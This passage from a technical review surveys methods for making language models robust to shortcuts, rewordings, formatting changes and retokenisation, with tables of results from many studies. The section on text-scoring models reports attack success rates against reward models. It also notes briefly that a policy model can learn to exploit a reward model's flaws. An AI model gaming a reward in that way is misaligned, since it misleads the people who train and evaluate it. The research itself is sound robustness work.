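Here f_θ is the classifier, ℓ is its loss and g_φ is the weight. The second network is trained to raise the weighted loss, so it gives more weight to examples that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier first learns the shortcuts during three ordinary passes through the data. After that, examples with high losses tend to be those that contradict the shortcuts. A constant added to every weight keeps easy examples in the training.

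| Training data | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Shortcut test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4, 83.6 | HANS: 62.6, 72.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 85.7, 85.4 | Symmetric: 55.1, 62.5 |
| QQP | 90.8, 87.9 | PAWS: 36.0, 53.7 |

The Symmetric test detects models that classify a claim without using the evidence. Inverting the weights, so that the hardest examples counted least, removed the improvement on the shortcut tests. The method also raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 74.9% to 79.1% on HANS and from 38.8% to 56.6% on PAWS.

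### Why smoothing can't supply this evidence

Minimax reweighting and adversarial training both minimise a worst-case loss. Adversarial training finds the change to each example that most increases the loss, and keeps the example's original label. Minimax reweighting gives more weight to the unchanged examples on which the model does worst, each of which has its own correct label.

A label-preserving perturbation set can't contain the change that HANS tests. Suppose the training data pair the premise "The lawyer saw the actor" with an identical hypothesis, labelled as entailment. Swapping the nouns in the hypothesis makes that label wrong. Training on this example gives the model no information about the swapped sentence if the perturbation set leaves it out, and teaches the model to predict entailment if the set includes it, which strengthens the shortcut. Counterexamples work because they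 pair the swapped sentence with a different label. *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023) also distinguishes changes that preserve a label from changes that alter it, and cites earlier work in which label-altering changes improved robustness.

To see what reweighting adds, suppose ten training pairs have complete word overlap and nine of them are entailments. A model that uses only word overlap must give all ten the same probability of entailment, and the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.9. The total loss is then 3.25, of which 2.30 comes from the one counterexample.

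If the counterexample counts twice, the best shared probability falls to 9/11 (about 0.82) and the lowest possible loss for this rule rises to 5.22. A model that also used word order could bring the loss close to zero in either case, so doubling the weight means that learning word order could reduce the loss by up to 5.22 instead of 3.25. If the data contain no counterexample, the overlap rule fits perfectly and there is nothing to reweight.

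Smoothing could still affect the rule indirectly. Training on perturbed examples with their labels raises the loss most on examples close to the decision boundary, and these may include some of MNLI's 727 counterexamples. Smoothing could also change which features are easiest for a model to use. But in these experiments, SMART and ALUM let each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001, which is very unlikely to turn one word into another, let alone swap two nouns.

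### The missing direct tests

There appears to be no published test of FreeLB, SMART or ALUM on HANS. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) studied transfer from MNLI to HANS using several BERT-based architectures, a debiasing method, smaller samples of the data and larger models, but it does not list adversarial training among its strategies.

The closest evidence comes from tests of other weaknesses. Fine-tuning with SMART raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on ANLI from 51.9% to 56.9%. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool earlier models in any way that worked, so we can't tell from a higher score which weakness shrank.

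Adversarial SQuAD is a more specific test. It adds a distracting sentence to a passage, which can mislead a model that looks for words from the question. The right answer stays the same, so smoothing might be expected to help. ALUM scored 60.4, against 56.2 for the time-matched model, but it also scored higher on ordinary SQuAD, with 90.8 against 89.6. The gap to a perfect score was about 10% smaller on the adversarial test and 12% smaller on the ordinary one, so ALUM may simply have been better at reading passages.

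In *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022) targeted shortcuts directly, but they perturbed attention instead of embeddings. Attention is how a transformer combines information from different tokens. Their adversary blocks the connections between tokens that change the output most when blocked, with a penalty on the number it blocks, and the model learns to keep its output the same. In "a smile on your face", for example, the adversary stops "on" from receiving information from "smile", which alone would be enough to predict positive sentiment.

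BERT's average over seven tasks rose from 76.4 to 77.6. Wu and colleagues also report large improvements in robustness on ANLI and PAWS. Blocking connections can weaken dependence on one keyword, but it doesn't give the model new labelled evidence about word order. It could do harm where the blocked connection carries information about who did what to whom.

A system from 2026 allows a rough comparison between FreeLB and a penalty on chosen rewordings. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained models to judge whether a syllogism is valid. The shortcut here is to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In the English task with irrelevant premises, they combined several methods against this bias on the same base model:

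| Added to the bias penalty and group reweighting | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error consistency between simple and complex wordings | 97.89% | 45.03 |
| The same, plus FreeLB | 99.47% | 57.53 |
| KL consistency between simple and complex wordings | 99.47% | 57.53 |

Shaikh and colleagues concluded that FreeLB and the KL penalty gave similar benefits, and they kept the KL penalty because it required less computation. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 190 items. If so, the score of 45.03 corresponds to four errors and 57.53 to one. The ranking score divides performance by a factor that grows with the measured bias, which magnifies small differences. A larger model with the KL penalty made no errors and scored 100.

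The training data may have mattered more than either form of smoothing. Shaikh and colleagues generated thousands of syllogisms, balanced so that believable conclusions were no more likely to be valid than unbelievable ones, which removes the correlation the shortcut relies on. In the multilingual task, their bias penalty alone gave 98.96% accuracy, and adding HANS examples raised it to 100%. Adding the KL penalty and group reweighting as well lowered it to 99.48%, a difference of about one item.

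## Does training on varied wording make a model insensitive to wording?

An obvious way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on the same request in many wordings. Developers can write the variants out as text or imitate them by perturbing the model's hidden states. Since 2025, researchers have tried both methods on models that write out their answers. These methods often raise the score on the worst wording, but they leave a large gap between the best and worst wordings. Paraphrase training has worked much better for detectors of AI-written text, where the tests closely resembled the training.

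### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Searching for the worst paraphrase of every request during training takes a lot of compute. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) looked for a substitute for that paraphrase in the model's hidden states.

They gave Llama-2-13b-chat the 100 requests from RobustAlpacaEval and their paraphrases, and scored the responses with a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. They represented each prompt by the hidden state of its last token after layer 20 of 40. The paraphrase with the worst response tended to be farther from the original request than paraphrases of the same request were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may all be closer to each other than to the original, whatever their effect on the response. The Spearman correlation between distance from the original and the drop in score was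 0.36, so distance is a weak guide to how much a paraphrase hurts the response.

Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), adds a perturbation δ to the hidden states at one layer. Ordinary latent adversarial training limits the size of δ and looks for the highest loss. LAP instead makes δ as large as it can while keeping the loss nearly the same:

max_δ ‖δ‖ subject to |J_δ − J_0| ≤ ε

J_0 is the loss on the example's correct response without the perturbation, and J_δ is the loss with it. The limit ε is meant to preserve the request's meaning, since a faithful paraphrase shouldn't make the correct response much less likely.

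The permitted perturbations no longer form a ball, so the search can't simply project δ back to the nearest permitted point. LAP uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. The search chooses δ to minimise the following expression and λ to maximise it:

−‖δ‖ + λ(|J_δ − J_0| − ε)

For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

1. Decide at random whether to use adversarial training or ordinary fine-tuning.
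2. For adversarial training, hold λ fixed and change δ to lower the expression above.
3. Hold δ fixed. Raise λ if the loss has risen by more than ε, and lower it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Freeze δ and update the model's parameters to lower J_δ.

Steps 2 to 4 are the inner loop and step 5 is the outer loop. The method needs no written paraphrases and adds no computation when people use the model.

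A small change in loss doesn't guarantee that δ resembles a paraphrase. The search can also enlarge δ in directions that have little effect on the later layers, which leaves the outer loop with little to correct. This is consistent with the experiments, where δ kept growing throughout the inner loop whatever the value of ε. The training signal is also mild, because the perturbed loss is at most ε above the ordinary loss if the limit holds. Fu and Barez plotted values of ε between 0.01 and 0.10.

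They fine-tuned three base models on good responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models had these worst-case and best-case win rates against GPT-4 on RobustAlpacaEval, in per cent:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44, 47.24 | 0.01, 43.62 | 0.04, 37.03 |
| 10,000 added paraphrases | 1.77, 39.78 | 1.64, 44.33 | 2.50, 40.36 |
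| Consistency between paraphrases | 3.09, 37.76 | 1.00, 42.85 | 1.36, 39.73 |
| Ordinary latent adversarial training | 2.04, 45.23 | 1.38, 37.32 | 2.50, 35.61 |
| LAP | 1.99, 49.79 | 1.59, 41.93 | 4.01, 37.08 |

LAP's worst-case win rate was about 0.5 to 4 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. But two other training methods did better than LAP on Llama-3-8B, and adding paraphrases did slightly better on Mistral-7B. Fu and Barez also tested three methods that leave the model unchanged and use more computation on each request. One of them, in which the model writes four drafts and chooses among them, reached 1.85% on Mistral-7B.

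These differences are tiny. With 100 requests, one request can move the rate by up to one point. The four-point gain on Llama-2-13B came from only 40 requests, where one request can move the rate by up to 2.5 points. Full LAP scored 1.99% on Llama-3-8B in the main comparison but 4.98% in a separate experiment that compared it with versions missing some parts, and that gap is larger than the gaps between most of the methods.

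LAP had a clearer effect on average quality. When Fu and Barez trained Llama-3-8B with LAP and then with preference training, its average win rate was 31.5%, compared with 24.6% when ordinary fine-tuning replaced LAP. The best case rose from 61.0% to 71.2%, but the worst case rose only from 4.8% to 5.1%, so the gap between them widened from 56 to 66 points.

### Training on many templates

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared training methods on real rewordings. They fine-tuned base versions of Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B on 48 datasets, including question answering, summarisation and sentiment. They tested the models on 11 datasets from kinds of task not used in training, such as entailment and commonsense reasoning.

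Each dataset came with several templates written by people. In one test question, the model had to choose whether a whispering couple or a tall person in front was the reason someone couldn't see a cinema screen. In some templates this was a question about the most plausible cause, in others it was a sentence to complete, and one template gave the two options before the situation. The main score was Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer have in common, allowing gaps.

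Four of the training methods used the ordinary loss and differed only in which templates they used and how they grouped them into batches. "Single" used one template per dataset. "All shuffled" mixed all templates and examples at random. "One at a time" used only one template in each batch, and "all in one batch" put every template of an example into the same batch.

The other two methods added a penalty. PPCL, a form of consistency training, compares the model's output distributions under different templates. If p and q are two such distributions, each averaged over the tokens of the correct answer, it penalises their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

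JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

CoIN, a contrastive method, compares hidden states. Let h be the hidden state for one prompt and answer, h⁺ the state for the same example in another template, and h⁻ the state for a different example. CoIN adds the penalty:

−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant, 0.05 in this study. Suppose h has a similarity of 0.9 with h⁺ and 0.8 with each of two other examples. The penalty is about 0.24, and falls to about 0.005 if the similarity with the other examples drops to 0.6. CoIN therefore rewards the model for placing rewordings of one example closer together than it places different examples.

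The table gives each method's score on the worst template, multiplied by 100. The last column is the best-to-worst gap divided by the average score, after averaging both over the four models:

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 30.8 | 41.6 | 21.0 | 51.9 | 56% |
| All shuffled | 40.6 | 48.5 | 31.0 | 45.8 | 45% |
| One at a time | 44.9 | 46.2 | 36.3 | 49.3 | 42% |
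| All in one batch | 45.2 | 46.7 | 37.9 | 46.4 | 40% |
| PPCL | 36.8 | 48.0 | 31.6 | 47.0 | 47% |
| CoIN | 39.2 | 48.0 | 30.2 | 53.0 | 43% |

Sadrieh and Štefánik found a remaining gap of 57% of performance after training on a single template, and 40 to 47% with methods that used several templates. Varied wording therefore removed about a sixth to a quarter of the relative gap.

Training on several templates also involves more updates, which alone could have raised the scores. To check this, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two small models on a single template for five passes through the data instead of one. The worst-template score reached 35.4 on Qwen3-0.6B and 24.2 on Llama-3.2-1B, well below the scores for "one at a time". Extra training therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

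The PPCL and CoIN penalties rarely did better than varying the templates alone. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B, at 67.3 against 66.8 for "all shuffled", but on the other models neither penalty was significantly better than the best template arrangement. The comparison may slightly favour the simpler methods, because the authors tuned PPCL's penalty weight only on the small models and took CoIN's settings from its original paper.

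### Why the penalties didn't transfer

Both penalties changed what they were designed to change, at least in some settings. CoIN's training uses the hidden state at the last token of the correct answer. At that position, the cosine similarity between rewordings of the same example was 0.74 to 0.79 higher than between different examples with CoIN, and at most 0.063 higher with every other method.

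Most of this advantage disappeared at the end of the prompt, before the model had seen any answer. On Llama-3.2-1B, the difference there was 0.21 for CoIN and 0.26 for "one at a time". A likely reason is that CoIN's training pairs allow a shortcut. Rewordings of an example have the same answer and contrasting examples have different answers, so the model can lower the penalty by grouping hidden states according to the answer it has just read, which a user's prompt doesn't include.

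Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same models and datasets, tested the remedy of applying CoIN's penalty at the last token of the prompt. The difference in similarity at that position rose to 0.61 on both small models, but Rouge-L fell by 0.4 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B, and the answers became no more consistent. Across training methods, models that grouped prompts by meaning tended to be more accurate, but this experiment suggests that the grouping did little to cause the higher accuracy.

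PPCL's penalty had a different problem. These are the average divergences between templates on Llama-3.2-1B, measured at the first token of the answer:

| Training | New examples, trained tasks and templates | New tasks and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

PPCL gave the most consistent outputs on the tasks and templates it had trained on. On new tasks it was the least consistent of the three, behind even training on a single template. Varying the templates had already cut the divergence on familiar tasks by more than two thirds, so the explicit penalty had little left to improve. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, PPCL stayed slightly more consistent than "all shuffled" on new tasks.

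### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that the arrangement of templates matters because different templates push the model's parameters in different directions. While training with "all in one batch", they computed a separate gradient for each template of the same examples. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For 57% of the trainable parameters in Llama-3.2-1B and 64% in Llama-3.1-8B, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs, so raising such a parameter would lower the loss for one template and increase it for another.

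Averaging the gradients cancelled a little under a fifth of their length. The gradients conflicted most in the earliest layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of parameters with conflicting signs fell by about 23 percentage points from the first layer to the last, which fits the idea that early layers depend more on exact wording.

The share of conflicting signs is less striking than it seems, because a parameter counts as conflicting if any two templates disagree. If six templates had independent random signs, at least two would disagree on 97% of parameters. Ordinary training also averages conflicting gradients from different examples, so a comparison with examples in a single template would show how unusual this level is. Training on one template at a time doesn't remove the conflict, since successive updates can still undo each other. On the small models, "all in one batch" had slightly higher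 worst-template scores than "one at a time" but lower best-template scores, so the conflict may explain the lost peak performance better than it explains brittleness.

Sadrieh tried to resolve the conflict before each update. The method, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models:

1. For each template, set the smallest fifth of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the templates' gradients and note the sign of the total.
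3. Average only the gradients with that sign.

Suppose three templates have gradients of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4 for one parameter, and none is small enough to drop. The ordinary average is 0.1, but Prompt-TIES uses the average of the two positive values, 0.35. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops a random fifth of the entries and scales up the rest to compensate.

The thesis judged these methods mainly by per-example variance. It also measured how much variation is missed by looking only at the gap between the best and worst templates over a whole dataset. Suppose that gap is 20 points, but the average gap for individual questions is 50 points. Then 60% of the variation (1 − 20/50) depends on the combination of question and template, and no overall ranking of templates can explain it. This share averaged 54% across datasets and models. It was above 70% for most models on ANLI and WiC (a test of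 word meanings), but only 15% on HellaSwag, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

Methods that merge gradients roughly halved the per-example variance on the two small models, to about 0.06. Accuracy fell somewhat on Llama-3.2-1B, but on Qwen3-0.6B these methods were the most accurate and the most consistent. The best-to-worst gap for whole datasets hardly improved.

The variance figure leaves out questions that the model gets wrong under every template, since a consistently wrong model shouldn't count as robust. So a model can also improve its figure by getting difficult questions wrong every time. Sadrieh looked at six commonsense questions on which "all shuffled" had been especially inconsistent. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, and at least one of those answers was wrong.

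The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates from different templates don't share a set of coordinates, so comparing their signs parameter by parameter makes less sense. The thesis recommends "all shuffled" for the best accuracy, whereas the paper with Štefánik recommends "one at a time" for the most reliable worst case. Neither recommendation is firm, because most of the training in the thesis used only templates with the same expected answers, and the differences between the two arrangements were often small.

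### Correcting the effect of formatting

Varied training doesn't reliably make a model insensitive to changes in punctuation and layout either, even though these are smaller than rewordings. *When Punctuation Matters*, by Seleznyov and colleagues (2025), compared several remedies on 52 tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. The remedies included worked examples in the prompt, LoRA fine-tuning, and averaging over several templates. According to *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, by Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), LoRA didn't consistently improve robustness, even when the training prompts varied. Calibration, which corrects the output probabilities using their average over a batch of prompts, could help without retraining the model.

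Zhou and colleagues developed a correction of this kind that changes the model itself. They start from the observation that random changes to a prompt can shift a model's outputs systematically. If M(x) is the model's score for one answer, the average shift is:

E[M(x + δx)] − M(x)

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is positive, and unusual formatting lowers every score by 2 on average. A question that would have scored 1.5 then scores −0.5, so the model wrongly answers "no". Adding 2 to the score restores the right answer. But if 2 is added to every score, an ordinary prompt with a score of −1 gets +1, and a correct "no" becomes a wrong "yes". To reduce this problem, the main version of the correction uses a linear regression to estimate the shift for each prompt from the model's internal features. This requires clean and altered versions of some prompts, but not their correct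 answers.

The experiments used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B on classification tasks. For each task there were 200 examples with 200 alterations each. Format changes altered the structure around the question, and the test used different formats from the training. Text changes included typos, markup and invisible or lookalike characters. All figures are relative to the original accuracy, except for the share recovered:

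| Change and model | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Accuracy lost on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Format, Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Format, Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | 2.9% |
| Text, Llama | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Text, Olmo | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| Text, Qwen | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% |

The correction often recovered much of the loss, although results for Llama on format changes varied widely between tasks. The correction for text changes also reduced Llama's and Olmo's accuracy on clean prompts by more than a tenth, which is a poor trade-off if most users write clean prompts. The averages include only tasks where the model was initially accurate and the alterations lowered its performance, so they don't show the benefit on a typical task.

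In a preliminary test on longer answers, Zhou and colleagues corrected hidden states instead of final scores. Text changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 34 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of this loss, but one at layer 32 increased it. They also found that LoRA could help when trained on clean and altered examples of the same task, with correct answers, and that adding their correction could help further. The LoRA result differs from the earlier comparison, perhaps because they selected tasks with room for improvement.

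### Models that score or detect text

Some language models score texts instead of writing answers. These include reward models and rerankers, which score how relevant passages are to a search query. An attack on a scoring model succeeds if it makes a bad text outscore a good one, which is easier to check than whether a written answer is acceptable.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a retriever (which finds candidate passages), a reranker and a reward model against several kinds of change to their inputs. In paraphrase training, another model rewrote each text, and the training penalised the squared difference between the scores for the original and the rewrite. The other methods used simple edits such as typos and deleted words, token swaps chosen with gradients, perturbed embeddings, or inserted text.

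The attacks repeatedly edited a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one, for up to 512 steps with as many as 256 candidates per step. In the insertion test, success meant that adding an unrelated sentence to a good response raised its score. These are the success rates against the reward model, in per cent:

| Training against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
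|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training on paraphrases hardly helped, but none of the attacks was a paraphrase, so the experiment shows only that insensitivity to paraphrases gives little protection against other changes. Training on one of the other kinds of change did not reliably protect against another either. Training the reranker on inserted text cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2% but raised that of simple edits from 94.2% to 96.2%. Training it on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

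Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, and it still helped when the attacker was another model in training. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reward models, whose flaws it could learn to exploit. The version trained with the more robust reward model won 46% of comparisons judged by a third model, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. The gain is small, but it comes from texts that the trained model wrote itself, which no fixed list of edits would cover.

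Training on paraphrases had much larger benefits in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, where Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate how much of a text an AI had written. Its four classes were human writing, light AI editing, heavy AI rewriting and text written entirely by AI. They added versions of the AI-assisted texts rewritten by DIPPER, a paraphrasing model built to evade detectors, and kept the original labels. The table gives the accuracy on news articles for detectors trained on texts from GPT-4o and from Claude Sonnet 4, without and then with paraphrases in the training:

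| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 98.1%, 98.6% | 97.5%, 96.9% |
| DIPPER paraphrases added | 77.0%, 94.8% | 67.9%, 94.9% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-5.1, unseen in training | 62.1%, 86.9% | 49.0%, 81.3% |
| Original texts from the other model | 93.9%, 90.6% | 90.0%, 90.8% |

Adding only a quarter of the full amount of paraphrases raised the GPT-4o detector's accuracy on DIPPER texts from 77.0% to 90.8%. The gain also carried over to a new paraphraser, but not always to a new source of text. The GPT-4o detector lost about three points on Claude's writing.

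Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only the AI-assisted texts, so a detector can learn a new wording cue, namely that signs of machine paraphrasing rule out the human class. This cue can't explain all of the improvement, because the detector still has to distinguish the three AI-assisted classes. But authorship is partly a matter of wording, so these results are evidence of better selectivity more than of insensitivity to wording.

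### Familiar changes, model size and scoring

Training on varied wording works best when the test uses the same kind of change on the same task. The detectors were tested on new articles and a new paraphraser, but their task and classes stayed the same. The instruction-trained models were tested on new tasks and new templates at once. Sadrieh separated these conditions by also testing on new examples of the training tasks, with the same templates. Training on several templates helped more there than on unseen tasks, and the first few templates gave most of the benefit.

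Larger models seem to gain less from training on varied wording. Compared with a single template, "one at a time" raised the worst-template score by about 14 to 15 points on the two small models and by less than 5 on Qwen3-8B, and it lowered the score by almost 3 on Llama-3.1-8B. But the small models had all their parameters trained while the larger ones used LoRA, so the difference may come from size, training method or both. Sadrieh also left Qwen3-8B's output layer untrained, unlike Llama-3.1-8B's, and advises caution about the Qwen3-8B results. All the models trained on varied wording in these experiments had 13 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the largest current systems have.

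The choice of score can change the conclusion as well. Sadrieh and Štefánik also measured accuracy with likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers. On the worst template, the two measures disagreed:

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B: Rouge-L, accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B: Rouge-L, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 21.0, 40.3 | 30.8, 42.9 |
| One at a time | 36.3, 41.8 | 44.9, 42.8 |
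| All in one batch | 37.9, 35.0 | 45.2, 43.0 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, training on several templates raised Rouge-L by 14 points and left accuracy unchanged. On Llama-3.2-1B, "all in one batch" had the highest Rouge-L and the lowest accuracy. Much of the gain on the small models may come from writing answers in the expected form under every template, rather than from choosing the right answer more often. That is still useful to someone who reads the model's output. Sadrieh and Štefánik preferred Rouge-L to accuracy based on probabilities because a model can rank the right answer first and then write something else.

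## Can a model learn to treat every tokenisation of a text alike?

Two paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning, and even a new layout can suggest a different kind of answer. Changing how a tokeniser divides a text avoids this problem, because every character stays the same. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give an example like this one, with spaces left out:

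| Split | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard | What · word · is · the · shortest · ? |
| Alternative | What · wo · rd · is · th · e · shortest · ? |

Retokenisation splits the same text into different tokens, so the right answer stays the same. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, argue that this makes it a cleaner test than typos or paraphrases. A typo can change the wording, meaning and token boundaries at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model.

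People who type into a chat window always get the standard split. Other splits can arise when developers prune or replace a model's tokeniser after pretraining, as Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. Anyone who can send token numbers directly to a model can also choose the split. Models with downloadable weights and some online services allow this.

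### Partial invariance from ordinary training

Models learn to handle many unfamiliar splits without any training on them. Across 20 benchmarks, the most robust instruction-tuned model in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) kept 93.4% of its performance on randomly split prompts, and models kept up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Other models did much worse. On ARC-Challenge, *Broken Tokens?* reports losses of 1.8 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 14.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 37.4 for OLMo-2-7B.

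Those tests were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its accuracy on average, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Accuracy tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. Random splits usually make a prompt longer, but most of the loss remained when they used only splits within 5% of the standard length, so the position of the boundaries matters in itself.

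Jain and colleagues compared OLMo-2-7B's hidden states throughout pretraining at the end of a programming prompt tokenised in different ways. In most layers, the states moved closer to the one for the standard tokenisation as training went on, but never matched it. In the final layer, the average displacement grew. That layer only rescales the one before it, so part of the growth may come from the size of the vectors.

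The remaining sensitivity sometimes helps. The instruction-tuned version of the model solved a few programming problems only under non-standard tokenisations. But sampling several answers to the standard prompt solved more problems for the same number of prompt tokens, so this is a weak reason to preserve the sensitivity.

### The effect of a single split

Accuracy doesn't show how much each boundary matters, so Wolf and colleagues measured the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) on a fixed continuation. They took twenty sentences and tried every way of splitting one token in two, 526 splits, on the base version of OLMo-2-7B. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which multiplies the continuation's probability by about 0.9. The loss fell for 39.2% of the splits.

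A few splits had much larger effects. In "The river had carved a deep canyon over", dividing "river" into "riv" and "er" raised the loss by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less likely. If distance is the number of added tokens, this split has distance 1, so the Lipschitz constant for the loss is at least 4.02 nats per added token, even though the model is fairly smooth around most splits.

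Wolf and colleagues could not predict well where a split would have a large effect. The choice of sentence explained 18% of the variance in a split's effect, and adding seven features, such as the token's length and frequency, raised this only to 21%. When they applied up to 20 random splits in a row, the average loss rose for every sentence. The effect of each further split grew in nine of the sixteen sentences and shrank in four. A test with only one or two splits may therefore greatly understate the effect of many splits.

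### Training on random splits

Researchers used random splits in training long before they studied them as attacks. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, trained translation models on randomly sampled splits and found consistent improvements, especially with little training data or text from an unfamiliar domain. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) adapted the idea to byte-pair encoding, a common tokenisation method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges pairs of pieces. It skips each merge with a small probability, usually 0.1, during training, but uses the standard split once the model is in use.

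*Multi-view Subword Regularization* (2021) fine-tunes multilingual models on labelled examples, each tokenised in two ways, and adds a consistency penalty based on the KL divergence between the two predictions. *StochasTok* (2025) is simpler and works with any tokeniser, because it takes the standard tokens and randomly splits some of them further. It was designed to teach models how words are spelled.

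Steger and colleagues tested whether such training also gives robustness. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 94.0% on standard splits but 29.8 points lower on random ones. When they searched for the split of each question that most favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1%. Fine-tuning on splits drawn uniformly at random from all those with a given number of added tokens raised accuracy on these worst-case splits to 69.6%, with no loss on standard splits. These questions are an unusually favourable test, since finer splits can reveal the letters they ask about.

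The choice of random splits determines the perturbation set. *StochasTok* only divides tokens in two, and both halves must be in the vocabulary. It can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Steger and colleagues found that samplers with wider coverage gave more protection against stronger searches, but sampling the same set of splits more evenly didn't help significantly.

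Ghosh and Jyothi got a much weaker result when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all 27 languages:

| Training | Accuracy, standard split | Accuracy, random splits | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| One standard copy of each question | 79.2% | 72.3% | 9.0% |
| 30 standard copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

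Training on varied splits raised accuracy on random splits by 3.0 points, but repeating the standard copies alone gave 1.9 points of that gain. The relative drop was the same as before training, so the model got better at the task without becoming less dependent on the tokeniser. The paper nevertheless describes training on varied splits as an effective remedy.

### Retokenise the prompt, not the answer

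Randomly splitting tokens during pretraining can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. When Steger and colleagues pretrained a 50-million-parameter model with *StochasTok*, its perplexity on standard text rose from 29.77 to 53.06. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so that loss rose by 0.58 nats.

Wolf and colleagues explain this with two propositions. Let X be a text, T the split that the training program draws for it, and q(·|X) the distribution from which it draws T. P(X) is the model's total probability for the text, summed over all its splits. If the model must predict the randomly split text, the average loss is:

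E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(·|X))] + E[KL(q(·|X) ‖ P(·|X))]

The first term on the right measures how well the model predicts the text itself. H, the entropy of the random tokeniser, measures how unpredictable its choice of split is. The last term is zero if the model gives the possible splits the same relative probabilities as the tokeniser. No model can remove the entropy term, because nothing in the text determines which split the tokeniser chooses.

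Suppose a text has two equally likely splits and the model gives the text a total probability of 0.5. With a single standard split, the model could put all of that probability on it, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. With two splits, the average loss is lowest when the model puts 0.25 on each, which gives log 4, or about 1.39. The added loss is log 2, the entropy of the choice between the two splits. If the model put 0.4 on one split and 0.1 on the other, the average loss would rise to about 1.61, and the extra 0.22 is the KL term.

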